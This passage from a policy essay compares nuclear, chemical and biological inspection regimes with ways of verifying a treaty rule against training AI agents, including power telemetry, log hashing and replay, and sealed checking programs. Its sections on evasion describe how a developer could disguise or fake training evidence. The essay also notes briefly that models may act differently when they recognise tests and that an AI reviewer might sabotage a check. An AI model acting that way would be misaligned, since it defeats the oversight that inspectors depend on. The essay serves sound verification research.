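- They typically ask to be in the hall within two hours of giving notice. Some countries do not allow visits at night or at weekends.
- They look for unreported equipment and changes to the pipes, measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls, and wipe surfaces for uranium dust.
- They generally may not install cameras in the hall, and they seldom take gas samples there.
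- They compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container that the IAEA and the national authority have both sealed.

For smaller plants, Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, gives 4 to 12 visits and the same two hours.

The enrichment measurement is a go/no-go test of whether the gas contains less than 20% uranium-235, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. It need not reveal anything else about the process. Durst and colleagues also stress that the IAEA does not need to check the inside of the centrifuge. The casing hides the rotor and bearings, so inspectors can walk the whole length of the hall without seeing the most valuable secrets.

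The main weakness of the arrangement is that a plant can break the rules between visits. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) considered a plant an eighth the size of a large commercial one, with a month's output of reactor fuel in stock. They estimated that, once staff had changed the piping, the plant could take three days to make 1.7 times the amount of uranium that the IAEA associates with one bomb.

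If inspectors make k visits on random days of the year, the chance that at least one falls within a given period of d days is 1 − (1 − d/365)^k. For three days and 14 visits, that is about 11%. The true chance would be higher, because the staff would also need time to change the pipes. The IAEA has since added measures to deal with such weaknesses. Its guidance mentions random inspections at short notice, instruments on the pipes and, since 1996, wiping surfaces inside the halls for traces of forbidden enrichment. Uranium dust can remain after a plant has gone back to making reactor fuel, so inspectors can detect a violation after it has ended.

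A host can also stretch the idea of managed access too far. When inspectors arrived at Brazil's Resende plant in 2004, large parts of it were behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected proprietary technology. The two sides agreed on a visit later that year, as Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) recount in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

### Chemical plants and the President's veto

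Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit ordinary factories as well as military sites. They have to establish that a site is not making or hiding chemical weapons, while the owner wants to keep its production process, customers or unrelated military work secret. Most visits are routine inspections of sites that a country has declared. A member country that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site there, declared or not.

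The convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure for a challenge inspection. After the team reaches the country, the host has up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter, and the two sides use that time to negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products
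- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered has nothing to do with the suspected violation. This duty gives the host a reason to find another way to address the suspicion. The confidentiality rules cover what inspectors remember as well as what they write down. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation, and a special commission can hear disputes over leaks.

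The United States added its own limits on inspections when it put the treaty into domestic law through the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The U.S. Code makes it illegal to wilfully refuse or delay an inspection, but its *National Security Exception* allows the President to deny an inspection of any American facility if the President determines that it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The word "may" makes this test easy to meet. The Senate also made it a condition of ratification in 1997 that inspectors' samples stay in the country, and the Act forbids sending them to a foreign laboratory for analysis.

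The convention gives no country a right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a presidential refusal could be lawful in the United States and still breach the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used the power. Critics such as Amy Smithson, then at the Stimson Center, warned in the late 1990s that other governments would claim the same exceptions. The rule on samples also weakens the evidence, because a foreign government has to trust an American laboratory's analysis of an American sample.

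Managed access has worked well at declared sites. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. Managed access has done much less about undeclared stockpiles. Inspectors confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and six months later attackers used the Russian-developed nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England. Challenge inspections are meant for such suspicions, but no member had requested one by 2025. Governments seem to regard a request as too serious an accusation.

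### The biological weapons protocol that failed

Biology is harder to inspect because a laboratory can grow a large culture from a tiny sample and sterilise its equipment afterwards. Vaccine makers also use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would. From 1995 the members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a protocol to add verification measures, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to them, as well as investigations of suspected violations. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which conducted the talks, drafted an annex on confidentiality.

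On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator rejected the proposed biological weapons protocol. Mahley (2001) argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Kellerhals (2001) reported in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* that the United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work and the international system of export controls.

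The two main objections were that inspectors would miss violations and that they would learn secrets. These were very hard to answer together, because inspectors who saw more would be better at catching violations but would also learn more secrets, so a government that raises both objections can reject almost any draft.

The objection about secrets was probably sincere. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials said all of this was defensive and legal. Under the protocol, the United States might have had to declare some of the laboratories involved, and foreign visitors might have disagreed that the work was defensive.

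People who followed the talks disagreed about the US decision to reject the protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims called it "a huge mistake" in the subtitle of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. According to the introduction to Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the retired American ambassador James Leonard told Congress two weeks before the rejection that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the country safer. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, thought the talks would have failed anyway because some other governments wanted to weaken the convention.

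Mahley was probably right that a short visit would seldom catch a careful violator. But supporters wanted the protocol mainly to make governments less sure they could hide a weapons programme, and even imperfect visits might have done that. The convention still has no inspectors 25 years later. An AI inspectorate would face the same two objections, because developers also use much of the same equipment for permitted and forbidden work and can erase much of the evidence.

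### A yes or no from a nuclear warhead

Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector might have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead and not a decoy. But an ordinary radiation reading could reveal the mix of materials inside and the dimensions of the hollow sphere that holds them. Every country with such weapons treats these details as top secret, according to I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*.

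An information barrier is a device that takes a classified measurement and shows the inspector only whether the item passed. Its detectors send their readings to a computer in a shielded box, which compares them with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turns on a green or red light. *Information barriers and authentication* says that the device must not release classified information and that the inspector must have good reason to believe the light reflects what is in the container. American laboratories demonstrated a version to Russian visitors in 2000, and Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but no treaty has used one.

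The hardest problem is deciding who should build the machine. The host could hide a switch in it that turns the light green for a decoy, and the inspectors could hide a memory in it that stores the secret readings until they get home. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, stress that both sides have to trust the same machine. This is difficult because the host won't let the inspectors take the machine apart once it has measured a warhead, and the inspectors won't trust a machine that the host has had to itself.

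One solution is for the two sides to agree on a design and make several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random to take home and dismantle, and the host uses another on the warhead and keeps it. If the host has tampered with one of two copies, the inspectors have an even chance of taking that one home. *Hardware Security at the Limit*, which treats warhead inspection as a problem of trusted hardware, lists "vintage verification" among its subjects, which means building the device from very old microchips. The makers of those chips could hardly have planned to rig a warhead inspection decades later.

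Researchers have also tried to avoid measuring the secret in readable form. They borrowed from the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a method from Princeton, the host secretly loads each detector i with N − n_i counts before the test, where n_i is the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would send to that detector and N is the same for every detector. A genuine warhead then adds n_i, so every detector ends at N apart from random noise, and the inspector learns nothing about n_i.

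The host could cheat by loading the detectors to match a decoy. The test therefore includes a second warhead that the inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use on which object. A host with a decoy must guess their choice, so its chance of passing each round is at most one in two. Its chance of passing all k rounds is at most 1/2^k, or about 3% for five rounds.

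Later designs tried to require less trust. R&D World describes CONFIDANTE, a system whose detector holds no secret information in advance, so the inspector can watch the measurement as it happens. A team led by Areg Danagoulian at MIT scrambles the signal physically, before it reaches any electronics that could be hacked. Two identical warheads would produce the same scrambled signal, so an inspector could compare their signals without being able to read them.

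Even a perfect device can only check the object in front of it, and the host might swap that object later. Britain and Norway rehearsed guarding against such a swap in a 2010 exercise (UK Government, 2012). The fictional country Torland let inspectors from neighbouring Luvania follow one of its last ten nuclear bombs through dismantlement and try to keep an unbroken record of where it was. An earlier UK Government (2010) report on the same project describes the work as a process of building trust.

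### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An inspector can walk past thousands of centrifuges without learning how to build one, because the casing hides the design and making the parts takes years of practice. But an inspector who reads a training recipe has learned it, and a secrecy agreement can't undo that. A plan for inspecting AI training should therefore avoid showing the full recipe to a whole team of inspectors.

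AI also has no equivalent of the 20% enrichment line. Uranium-235 gives off the same radiation in every country, and an operator can't redefine it. No instrument measures how autonomous or general a model is. The number of actions in a training episode is probably the closest substitute, but a developer could defeat it by splitting the training into one-step exercises.

Some chemical inspection rules would be useless at an AI training site. A host that is allowed to log off its computers can hide almost everything an inspector came to see. The 108 hours of negotiation would be just as bad, since staff could delete or rewrite many records in that time.

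AI is easier to inspect in one respect, though, because training software usually records what it does, so inspectors can examine a run long after it has ended. They would need to, because many runs are short. By the formula above, 14 random visits a year would have a 14% chance of coinciding with the four-day last stage of the chemistry model ether0, and only a 1.5% chance of coinciding with the 9.4-hour training of Lorup's laboratory agent. If the developer has kept the code, data and saved copies of the model, inspectors can also have part of the run replayed and compare the results. Like uranium dust, logs can reveal past activity, but they are much easier to remove. Inspectors therefore need separate evidence that the logs are genuine and complete, which cryptographic proofs may partly provide.

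An inspector could use a program as an information barrier, letting it read the logs and reward code and show only agreed answers. The same question arises of who should build it, because the developer could write a program that never reports an agent, or the inspectorate could write one that leaks parts of the recipe in its answers. This problem is easier to solve than with warheads, because both sides can read the same short program and confirm that the copy in use matches it. But they still have to trust the computer it runs on, and the developer could mislead the inspector by feeding the program logs from a different, harmless run.

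Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if there are enough of them. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a hundred answers could hold a short one-sentence secret of the kind Toner described. An inspector who could choose each question after hearing the previous answer might therefore be able to work out the secret. The two sides should agree on a short list of questions before the visit and not add to it on the day.

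### A managed-access plan for a training site

Suppose an international inspectorate visits a laboratory to check compliance with a tool-only rule. The laboratory declared 100 training runs last year. One was for a defence contract, and the government has classified its method. The methods for the other 99 are ordinary trade secrets, as most training methods still are.

The inspectors give two hours' notice, as they would at a centrifuge plant. From then on, nobody at the laboratory may delete or change a record. Two hours is enough to cover whiteboards and move visitors, but probably not to forge a consistent set of logs for a long run. The agreed program then checks all 100 runs, and the inspectors choose ten at random to examine more closely. If the developer has falsified one run well enough to fool the program, the inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of choosing it.

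| What is at the site | Treatment | What the inspectors get |
|---|---|---|
| List of runs, with dates and computing used | Shown | The full list, with a number in place of the classified run's name |
| Computer halls | Shown | A walk from end to end, to compare the equipment with the declaration |
| Tool permissions and limits on task length | Shown | The original files for the chosen runs |
| Screens, whiteboards and plans for future products | Covered | A written description of what kind of thing is under each cover |
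| Learning rates, data proportions and similar settings | Covered | The settings file with those lines blacked out |
| Reward code | Queried by software | Whether the score depends on one answer or a chain of actions |
| Logs of the model's actions | Queried by software | The longest episode, and whether the model used any undeclared tool |
| Training environments | Queried by software | How many there are, their general subjects, and whether they respond to the model's actions |
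| Content of classified training data | Refused | A signed record of the refusal |
| Copies of weights, code or logs to take away | Refused | Their own notes, which stay at the site in a jointly sealed safe |

With the software answers, inspectors whom secrecy law would otherwise exclude could also take part again. Foreign inspectors could probably receive the answers even if the recipe were under export control. For the classified run, the responsible agency would have to agree beforehand that the answers are unclassified. The demonstration for the Russian visitors is a useful precedent because they saw an unclassified result from a classified measurement.

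Sometimes the program can't produce a clear result, for instance because the reward is another AI model rather than a simple formula. One inspector whom both sides accept should then read the reward code in a closed room and report only the conclusion. This follows the chemical inspection rule that allows individual inspectors into the most sensitive places. The inspector would then know the method, so the developer could reasonably ask for a promise not to work for a competitor for some years. For the classified run, the inspector would also need a clearance.

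The power to refuse should be narrow. A company could cover its trade secrets, but it could not refuse an agreed software question. Only a named senior official could do that, for reasons of national security, and anyone else who blocked the inspection would break the law. American chemical weapons law divides the power in much the same way, though this plan would require the official to give a reason. Each refusal would go into a record with five entries:

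- the exact question or item, and the time of the request
- the name and office of the person who refused
- the legal ground, with the number of the order or classification guide
- any substitute that the laboratory or government offered
- the question about compliance that remains unanswered

Both sides would sign the record and each keep a copy. If the legal ground is classified, an unclassified version should give the date, the office and the unanswered question. Otherwise the inspectors could not show anyone why their report has a gap.

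A refusal shouldn't count as a pass, or as proof of a violation, since the secret may be real. The inspectorate would mark the run "not established", give the government ten working days to offer another way of answering the question, and then take the matter to its governing board. Durst and colleagues describe a similar process at the IAEA. When a host conceals too much, the matter can go to the agency's board, and inspectors typically return once the two sides have clarified the limits.

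An inspectorate may also lower its standards to make its job easier. Kuperman and colleagues describe how the IAEA aimed for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of material from the largest nuclear fuel plants, admitted that it could not reach that target, and then adopted a weaker goal that its instruments could meet. An AI inspectorate could similarly drop the questions that governments most often refuse to answer. This would be harder to hide if it had to publish each year how many runs it had marked "not established" and which questions led to that result.

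## How to check a training run without seeing the method

The managed-access plan depends on software that lets an inspector check facts about a training run without seeing the method. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early design. At random moments during training, AI chips would save part of the model and record its hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can turn back into the file. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the model.

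An inspector who found a hash on a chip could demand the matching transcript. The two sides would then repeat parts of the training on a neutral cluster, a set of computers with no outside connection that both sides trust. The inspector would learn whether the transcript was genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules, but would not see the data or settings. Shavit thought the properties inspectors could check this way included the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning, which is close to what they would need to check under a tool-only rule.

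Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021, could catch most runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within a month of their end. But nobody had a provably secure way to detect a faked transcript. It was also unclear how the design would handle reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, which is how agentic training usually works.

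Two large studies followed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examined several possible agreements. According to IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the second study, its technical and political assumptions were deliberately pessimistic.

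Experts still disagree about how soon any of this could work. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) expects new tools to make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A tool-only rule adds another difficulty. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a developer can turn an existing model into an agent with far less computing.

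### Measuring computing and power

An inspectorate learns least about a method when it only measures how much computing a developer does. It can put a meter on each server's power supply and count the hours that the chips were active. The developer declares its runs, and the inspectorate works out how many chip-hours they should have taken. One version by Baker and colleagues uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

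Efficiency here means the share of a chip's maximum speed that well-run training achieves. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 units of work an hour and good engineers get half of that. A declared run of 5 million units should then take 10,000 chip-hours. If the meters recorded 12,000, the developer may have used the other 2,000 for a secret run, or its chips may have worked at 42% efficiency instead of 50%. With that much uncertainty, this check could not detect a run as small as the one that trained Lorup's laboratory agent, which took fewer than ten chip-hours.

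Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection. It is better suited to enforcing a limit on total compute, such as the cap on exempt programmes, than to finding one small run.

Finer measurements can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, the computer works out how to change the model's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model on the same data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in gauges, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without access to any code or data. They then tested the software against 20 families of disguise. It detected only 43% of the training hidden by the hardest family, which it had not encountered before.

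A developer could also forge the readings, since its own software reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the gauges. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks for signals that might still be useful when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer it sits in.

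Inspectors could also bring their own measuring instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise mixed small training updates into a lot of ordinary use, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power as the weights change raised detection to at least 98%. These results come from a single chip, and an inspectorate would need physical access to every chip it wanted to measure.

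It is less clear how well such measurements would work for agentic reinforcement learning, which was not among the three kinds of training Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. An agent in training spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use, and its weights change only occasionally. That pattern resembles the disguise they found hardest to detect. Some developers also generate the attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another, so a probe on the first group would never record an update.

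In one round of tests, Rahman and Tajdari hid training among up to 20 times as much ordinary use, and their improved software still detected 87% to 100% of the disguises from that round that it had not seen before. But even a perfect detector would show only that training took place. The chemistry model and the laboratory agent both learned by making attempts and then updating, so their power traces might look much the same. An agent's pauses while it waits for its tools could perhaps distinguish them, but that is a guess and too uncertain to base a treaty on.

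### Committing to the logs and replaying a sample

Logs can answer the question that power readings can't, as long as the developer cannot rewrite them once it knows what the inspector will check. To prevent that, the developer commits to them in advance:

1. During training, it computes hashes of the code, the environments, each batch of attempts and regular saved copies of the model. It gives the inspectorate only the hashes.
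2. After training, the inspectorate picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two saved copies.
3. The developer loads the files for those segments onto the neutral cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster starts from the first saved copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the second.

The comparison succeeds if ‖W′ − W‖ < ε, where W is the set of weights the developer saved, W′ is the set the replay produced, and ε is a small allowance for rounding errors.

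Reinforcement learning makes cheating easier. With an ordinary dataset, an inspectorate can require the developer to train on the data in a random order, which defeats any fake that depends on carefully arranged data. Baker and colleagues point out that this is impossible in reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training. They suggest checking that the developer did not generate the data in a way that would help it cheat, but they have no tested method. Requiring the developer to commit to each batch of attempts before using it would probably help, because a cheating developer would then have to invent a false history while the real run was under way.

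The environment must also respond as it did the first time. The neutral cluster can rerun a simulated laboratory, but a live website may have changed, so the log must contain every reply the model received. The model's attempts must be repeatable too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's outputs exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

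A dishonest developer could attack the replay through its code. It might submit a "training" program that simply copies in weights prepared elsewhere and hidden in the data. The replay would match perfectly, although no training had taken place. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the code to follow a fixed form:

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

Here W_i is the set of weights at step i. Each g is a gradient, a direction for changing the weights computed from the data, and u is a short rule for combining the gradients. Many common reinforcement learning algorithms use update rules of this form. The check also leaves the reward hidden, since the inspector only has to know that the weights changed by learning from it.

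Commitments can't reveal a run that the developer never logged. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, building on the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues. The operator would later have to match that traffic to its declared work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but the device had not been built when they published. They also assume that no hidden cable or radio link leaves the building.

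The operator could hide data in tiny variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

Replay takes computing time because the neutral cluster has to redo whatever it checks. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. In April 2026, Ansari still rated proofs of this kind as needing research.

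### How many segments to check, and what withholding does

If a fraction f of the logged segments is illicit and inspectors check n at random, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When 1% of the segments are illicit, 300 checks give a chance of about 95%. When only 0.1% are illicit, 300 checks give a chance of about 26%, and inspectors would need almost 3,000 to reach 95%.

These figures hold only if the log is complete and the checker recognises every illicit segment it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. If the developer left the forbidden run out of the log, no number of checks will find it.

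A random sample could easily miss a small agentic run. Suppose each segment covers one chip-hour, and a developer hides a run like Lorup's among the nearly 37,000 chip-hours of ether0's last stage. About nine segments would be illicit, and 300 random checks would have only a 7% chance of finding one. A better plan is to have a simple program count the actions in every logged episode, and to use compute-intensive replays only on a random sample, to test whether the logs are genuine. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment for a similar reason, since a developer could join the logs of different runs and a random sample would probably miss the few places where they meet.

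Secrecy weakens an inspection more than a small sample does. Suppose 1% of segments are illicit and the government withholds 10% of the log as classified, so the inspectors make their 300 checks in the other 90%. If s is the share of illicit segments in the withheld part, the inspectors' chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01(1 − s)/0.9)^300.

| Share of illicit segments in the withheld part | Chance of catching at least one |
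|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 81% |
| Nine-tenths | 28% |
| All | 0% |

The last row is the case to plan for, because a developer that knows which segments will stay secret can put the violation there. Inspectors would then have no chance of finding it, even if they checked every visible segment. To report honestly, they would have to say that they found nothing in 90% of the log and know nothing about the rest. Saying only that they "checked 300 random segments and found no violation" would be true but badly misleading.

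Checking the withheld part of a training run requires a person or a program to examine it. The government could let a cleared inspector do this, or it could let an agreed program read the withheld segments and release only the results. If it refuses both, it should at least hand over hashes of the withheld logs, so that a later inspection can detect any changes to them.

Interviews might also help. Baker and colleagues suggest sending all relevant employees to an office that the inspectorate controls, for visits of equal length, so that their employer can't tell who reported something. But staff on a classified project would need legal permission to talk, and the agency that grants it might be the one under suspicion.

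### A checking program in a sealed environment

A program that reads the reward code and the logs can address the main question directly. It has to run where the developer can't change its answer and the inspector can't copy what it reads. Information barriers provide similar protection in warhead inspections. The program can run on the neutral cluster or in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and signs a statement of which program it ran.

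The two sides first agree on the program and record its hash. The developer then loads files that match its earlier commitments, the program reads them, and the environment releases a fixed set of answers and erases everything else. For agentic reinforcement learning, the program could count the actions in each episode, list the tools the model used, and check whether the score for one action depended on what happened later.

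Some rewards and environments are too complicated to check with simple rules. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests having an AI system review a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings about compliance. The system might recognise, for example, that thousands of one-step exercises add up to training an agent. Scher also notes that inspectors would have to make sure every required review took place, and trust that the developer hadn't tricked the system and that the system hadn't sabotaged the check itself.

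Reading logs takes much less computation than repeating the training. The main obstacle is the hardware. Ansari says trusted execution environments on AI chips need more research before governments could rely on them. The versions described in that survey could not yet cover a job spread over several chips, so they could not be used to replay a large run, though one machine may be enough to read its logs. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's older sealed environment, SGX, and a government with physical access to the machine would have more ways to attack it. The neutral cluster therefore seems safer for inspections between rival countries.

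### Who may read the checking program

Both sides normally want to read the program before it runs, to check that the other has not rigged it. But a program that recognises a secret method of training agents needs a rule describing that method. The rule would be as secret as the method, so anyone barred from seeing the method could not read the rule either.

The two sides could divide the program that analyzes the training logs into a public part and a secret part. Everyone could read the public part, which would measure general facts such as the number of actions in an episode. Cleared experts would write and read the secret part, which would check for the hidden method, and the inspectorate would report that part's result separately. Foreign inspectors could test the secret part on logs from runs they had prepared, some of agents and some of tools. This would show whether it detects ordinary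 agents, but not whether it detects agents trained with the hidden method, because the inspectors would not know how to prepare an example.

Inspectors may want to keep some of their tests secret, because a developer that knows every test can train around them. Shavit observes that the IAEA does not disclose all its methods of detecting nuclear activity. Baker and colleagues would allow partly undisclosed tests in a sealed environment if they output only a few bits. As a further safeguard, the developer could read the tests after committing to its logs but before the tests run. It could then object to a test that leaks too much, but could no longer change the logs.

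A yes or no is a poor answer when people disagree about what an agent is. Suppose 90% of the episodes in a run end after one answer, 9% involve three actions and 1% involve 200. The average is about three actions, so a program that uses the average might report a tool, while one that uses the longest episode would report an agent. A foreign government could not tell from either answer which definition the program had applied.

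The program should therefore report the measurements as well as the verdict. It could give the percentage of episodes in each of six length bands, the length of the longest episode, the number of tools, and the number of subjects the environments covered. Each government could then apply its own cut-off. Six whole-number percentages carry at most about 40 bits, so they are much less likely to reveal the method than the answers to a long series of questions chosen by the inspector. A person would still have to judge whether an agent is general enough to be forbidden.

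### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could in theory remove the need for a neutral cluster. The developer would commit to its code, data and starting model. The two sides would then write the claim they want to check as equations, for example that every change to the weights followed from the committed data and that every reward depended on a single answer. The developer's computers would produce a proof that anyone could check, including foreign inspectors and the public.

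The problem is that the proof takes so long to produce. Shavit judged in 2023 that the method was too inefficient for cutting-edge training, and Ansari repeated that judgement in 2026. Kaizen, a system cryptographers presented in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Lorup's laboratory agent has 900 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, proving a single step would take more than nine days, and a step in training a language model usually involves much more data.

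Proving a claim about the logs alone should take far less computation than proving one about the training. For example, the developer could prove that no episode in its committed logs has more than one action. Inspectors would still need random replays to establish that those logs had produced the model.

Even an efficient proof would cover only the claim as the two sides had written it. A developer that split long tasks into one-step exercises could give a valid proof that every reward depended on one answer. The inspectors could forbid this trick only if they knew about it and could describe it in the equations. The proof also could not rule out a second run that the developer never mentioned.

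### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model is the easiest of these methods to carry out today. Inspectors give the model tools and long tasks and record how well it does. They do not need to see the weights, code or data, and the developer mainly has to provide access to the model. But Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has.

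Test results are evidence of what a model can do, and inspectors have to infer from them how it was trained. A model may handle a long task because its developer trained it to, or because of the software around it, as with Coscientist. Testing the model before and after its last stage of training would help distinguish these causes. A jump in its success at long tasks would be a good reason to ask for the logs.

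The inspectors also have to choose the right tasks. Lorup's agent, for instance, improved only at the kind of task it had practised, so an inspector who didn't know what that was could easily test the wrong skill and see no improvement. Even a bare list of the training environments' subjects is therefore very useful.

Scher treats an unexplained improvement in a model's abilities as a reason to investigate further, but warns that it can't be definitive evidence. Researchers cannot yet predict well how a given amount of training will affect those abilities. Models are also increasingly able to recognise tests and may behave differently when they do, so a poor test result is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

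Inspectors may also test the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues describe how a company may keep many versions, including internal ones and ones made for particular customers, so a good result for the public product is weak evidence about the rest. Inspectors should compare the hash of the tested weights with that of the last saved copy in the training log. For a model that only the military uses, the government might refuse even this test, and inspectors would have only the measurements of computing.

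### Four grades of verdict

A verdict should state what the inspectors found and how much they were able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at the lowest level. The highest levels would include surprise inspections and taking hardware apart, and Ansari notes that Brundage and colleagues consider these levels not yet feasible. An inspectorate enforcing a tool-only rule could use a similar scale that also shows where secrecy prevented checks.

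| Grade | What the inspectors did | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | Ran the agreed program on all the logs, replayed a random sample, and matched the declared runs to the measured computing | Whether the declared runs followed the rule, and the chance that they missed a violation of a stated size |
| Inspection with listed gaps | Did the same for part of the work, and recorded who withheld the rest and why | The same for the part they checked, and nothing about the gaps |
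| Compute accounted for, method unseen | Matched the computing to declared runs, but could not examine the code or logs | Roughly how much computing the work used, but not whether it trained an agent |
| No finding | Could not examine the work or trust the measurements | Nothing about compliance |

The grade describes how complete the inspection was, so the inspectors report any violation separately. They might find a forbidden agent even in an inspection with many gaps, or find nothing wrong in a full one. The report should also give the definition of "agent" they used and the measurements behind it.

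A laboratory might have 100 training runs, one of them classified. If the responsible agency lets the inspection program read the classified logs and allows a replay of a sample, the laboratory can still get a full inspection. If the agency allows only a power meter, the classified run is labeled "compute accounted for, method unseen", and the laboratory as a whole is labeled "inspection with listed gaps". The inspection report should measure the gap in computing as well as in runs, because one run in 100 could use half of the laboratory's chips. Even a small gap could still hide an agentic run.

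All four grades apply only to computers that the inspectorate knows about. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem for any such agreement. He cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop about half of the new techniques in two leading models. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

A low grade should lead to further investigation. Baker and colleagues list several steps an inspectorate could take when its evidence is unclear. It could ask for an explanation, inspect the suspicious site more closely, or let more people see the developer's records. In an extreme case, it could ask the developer to switch off some computers during the investigation. Each step adds to the developer's burden, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

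The inspectorate should also be able to revise a grade. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely until better ways of checking them exist, and the same could be done with classified logs. If the government declassified a run after ten years, inspectors could compare the logs with the hashes they had received at the time and run the agreed program. They might discover a violation long after the agent had gone into use, but an official who expected it to be discovered eventually would have less reason to hide it.
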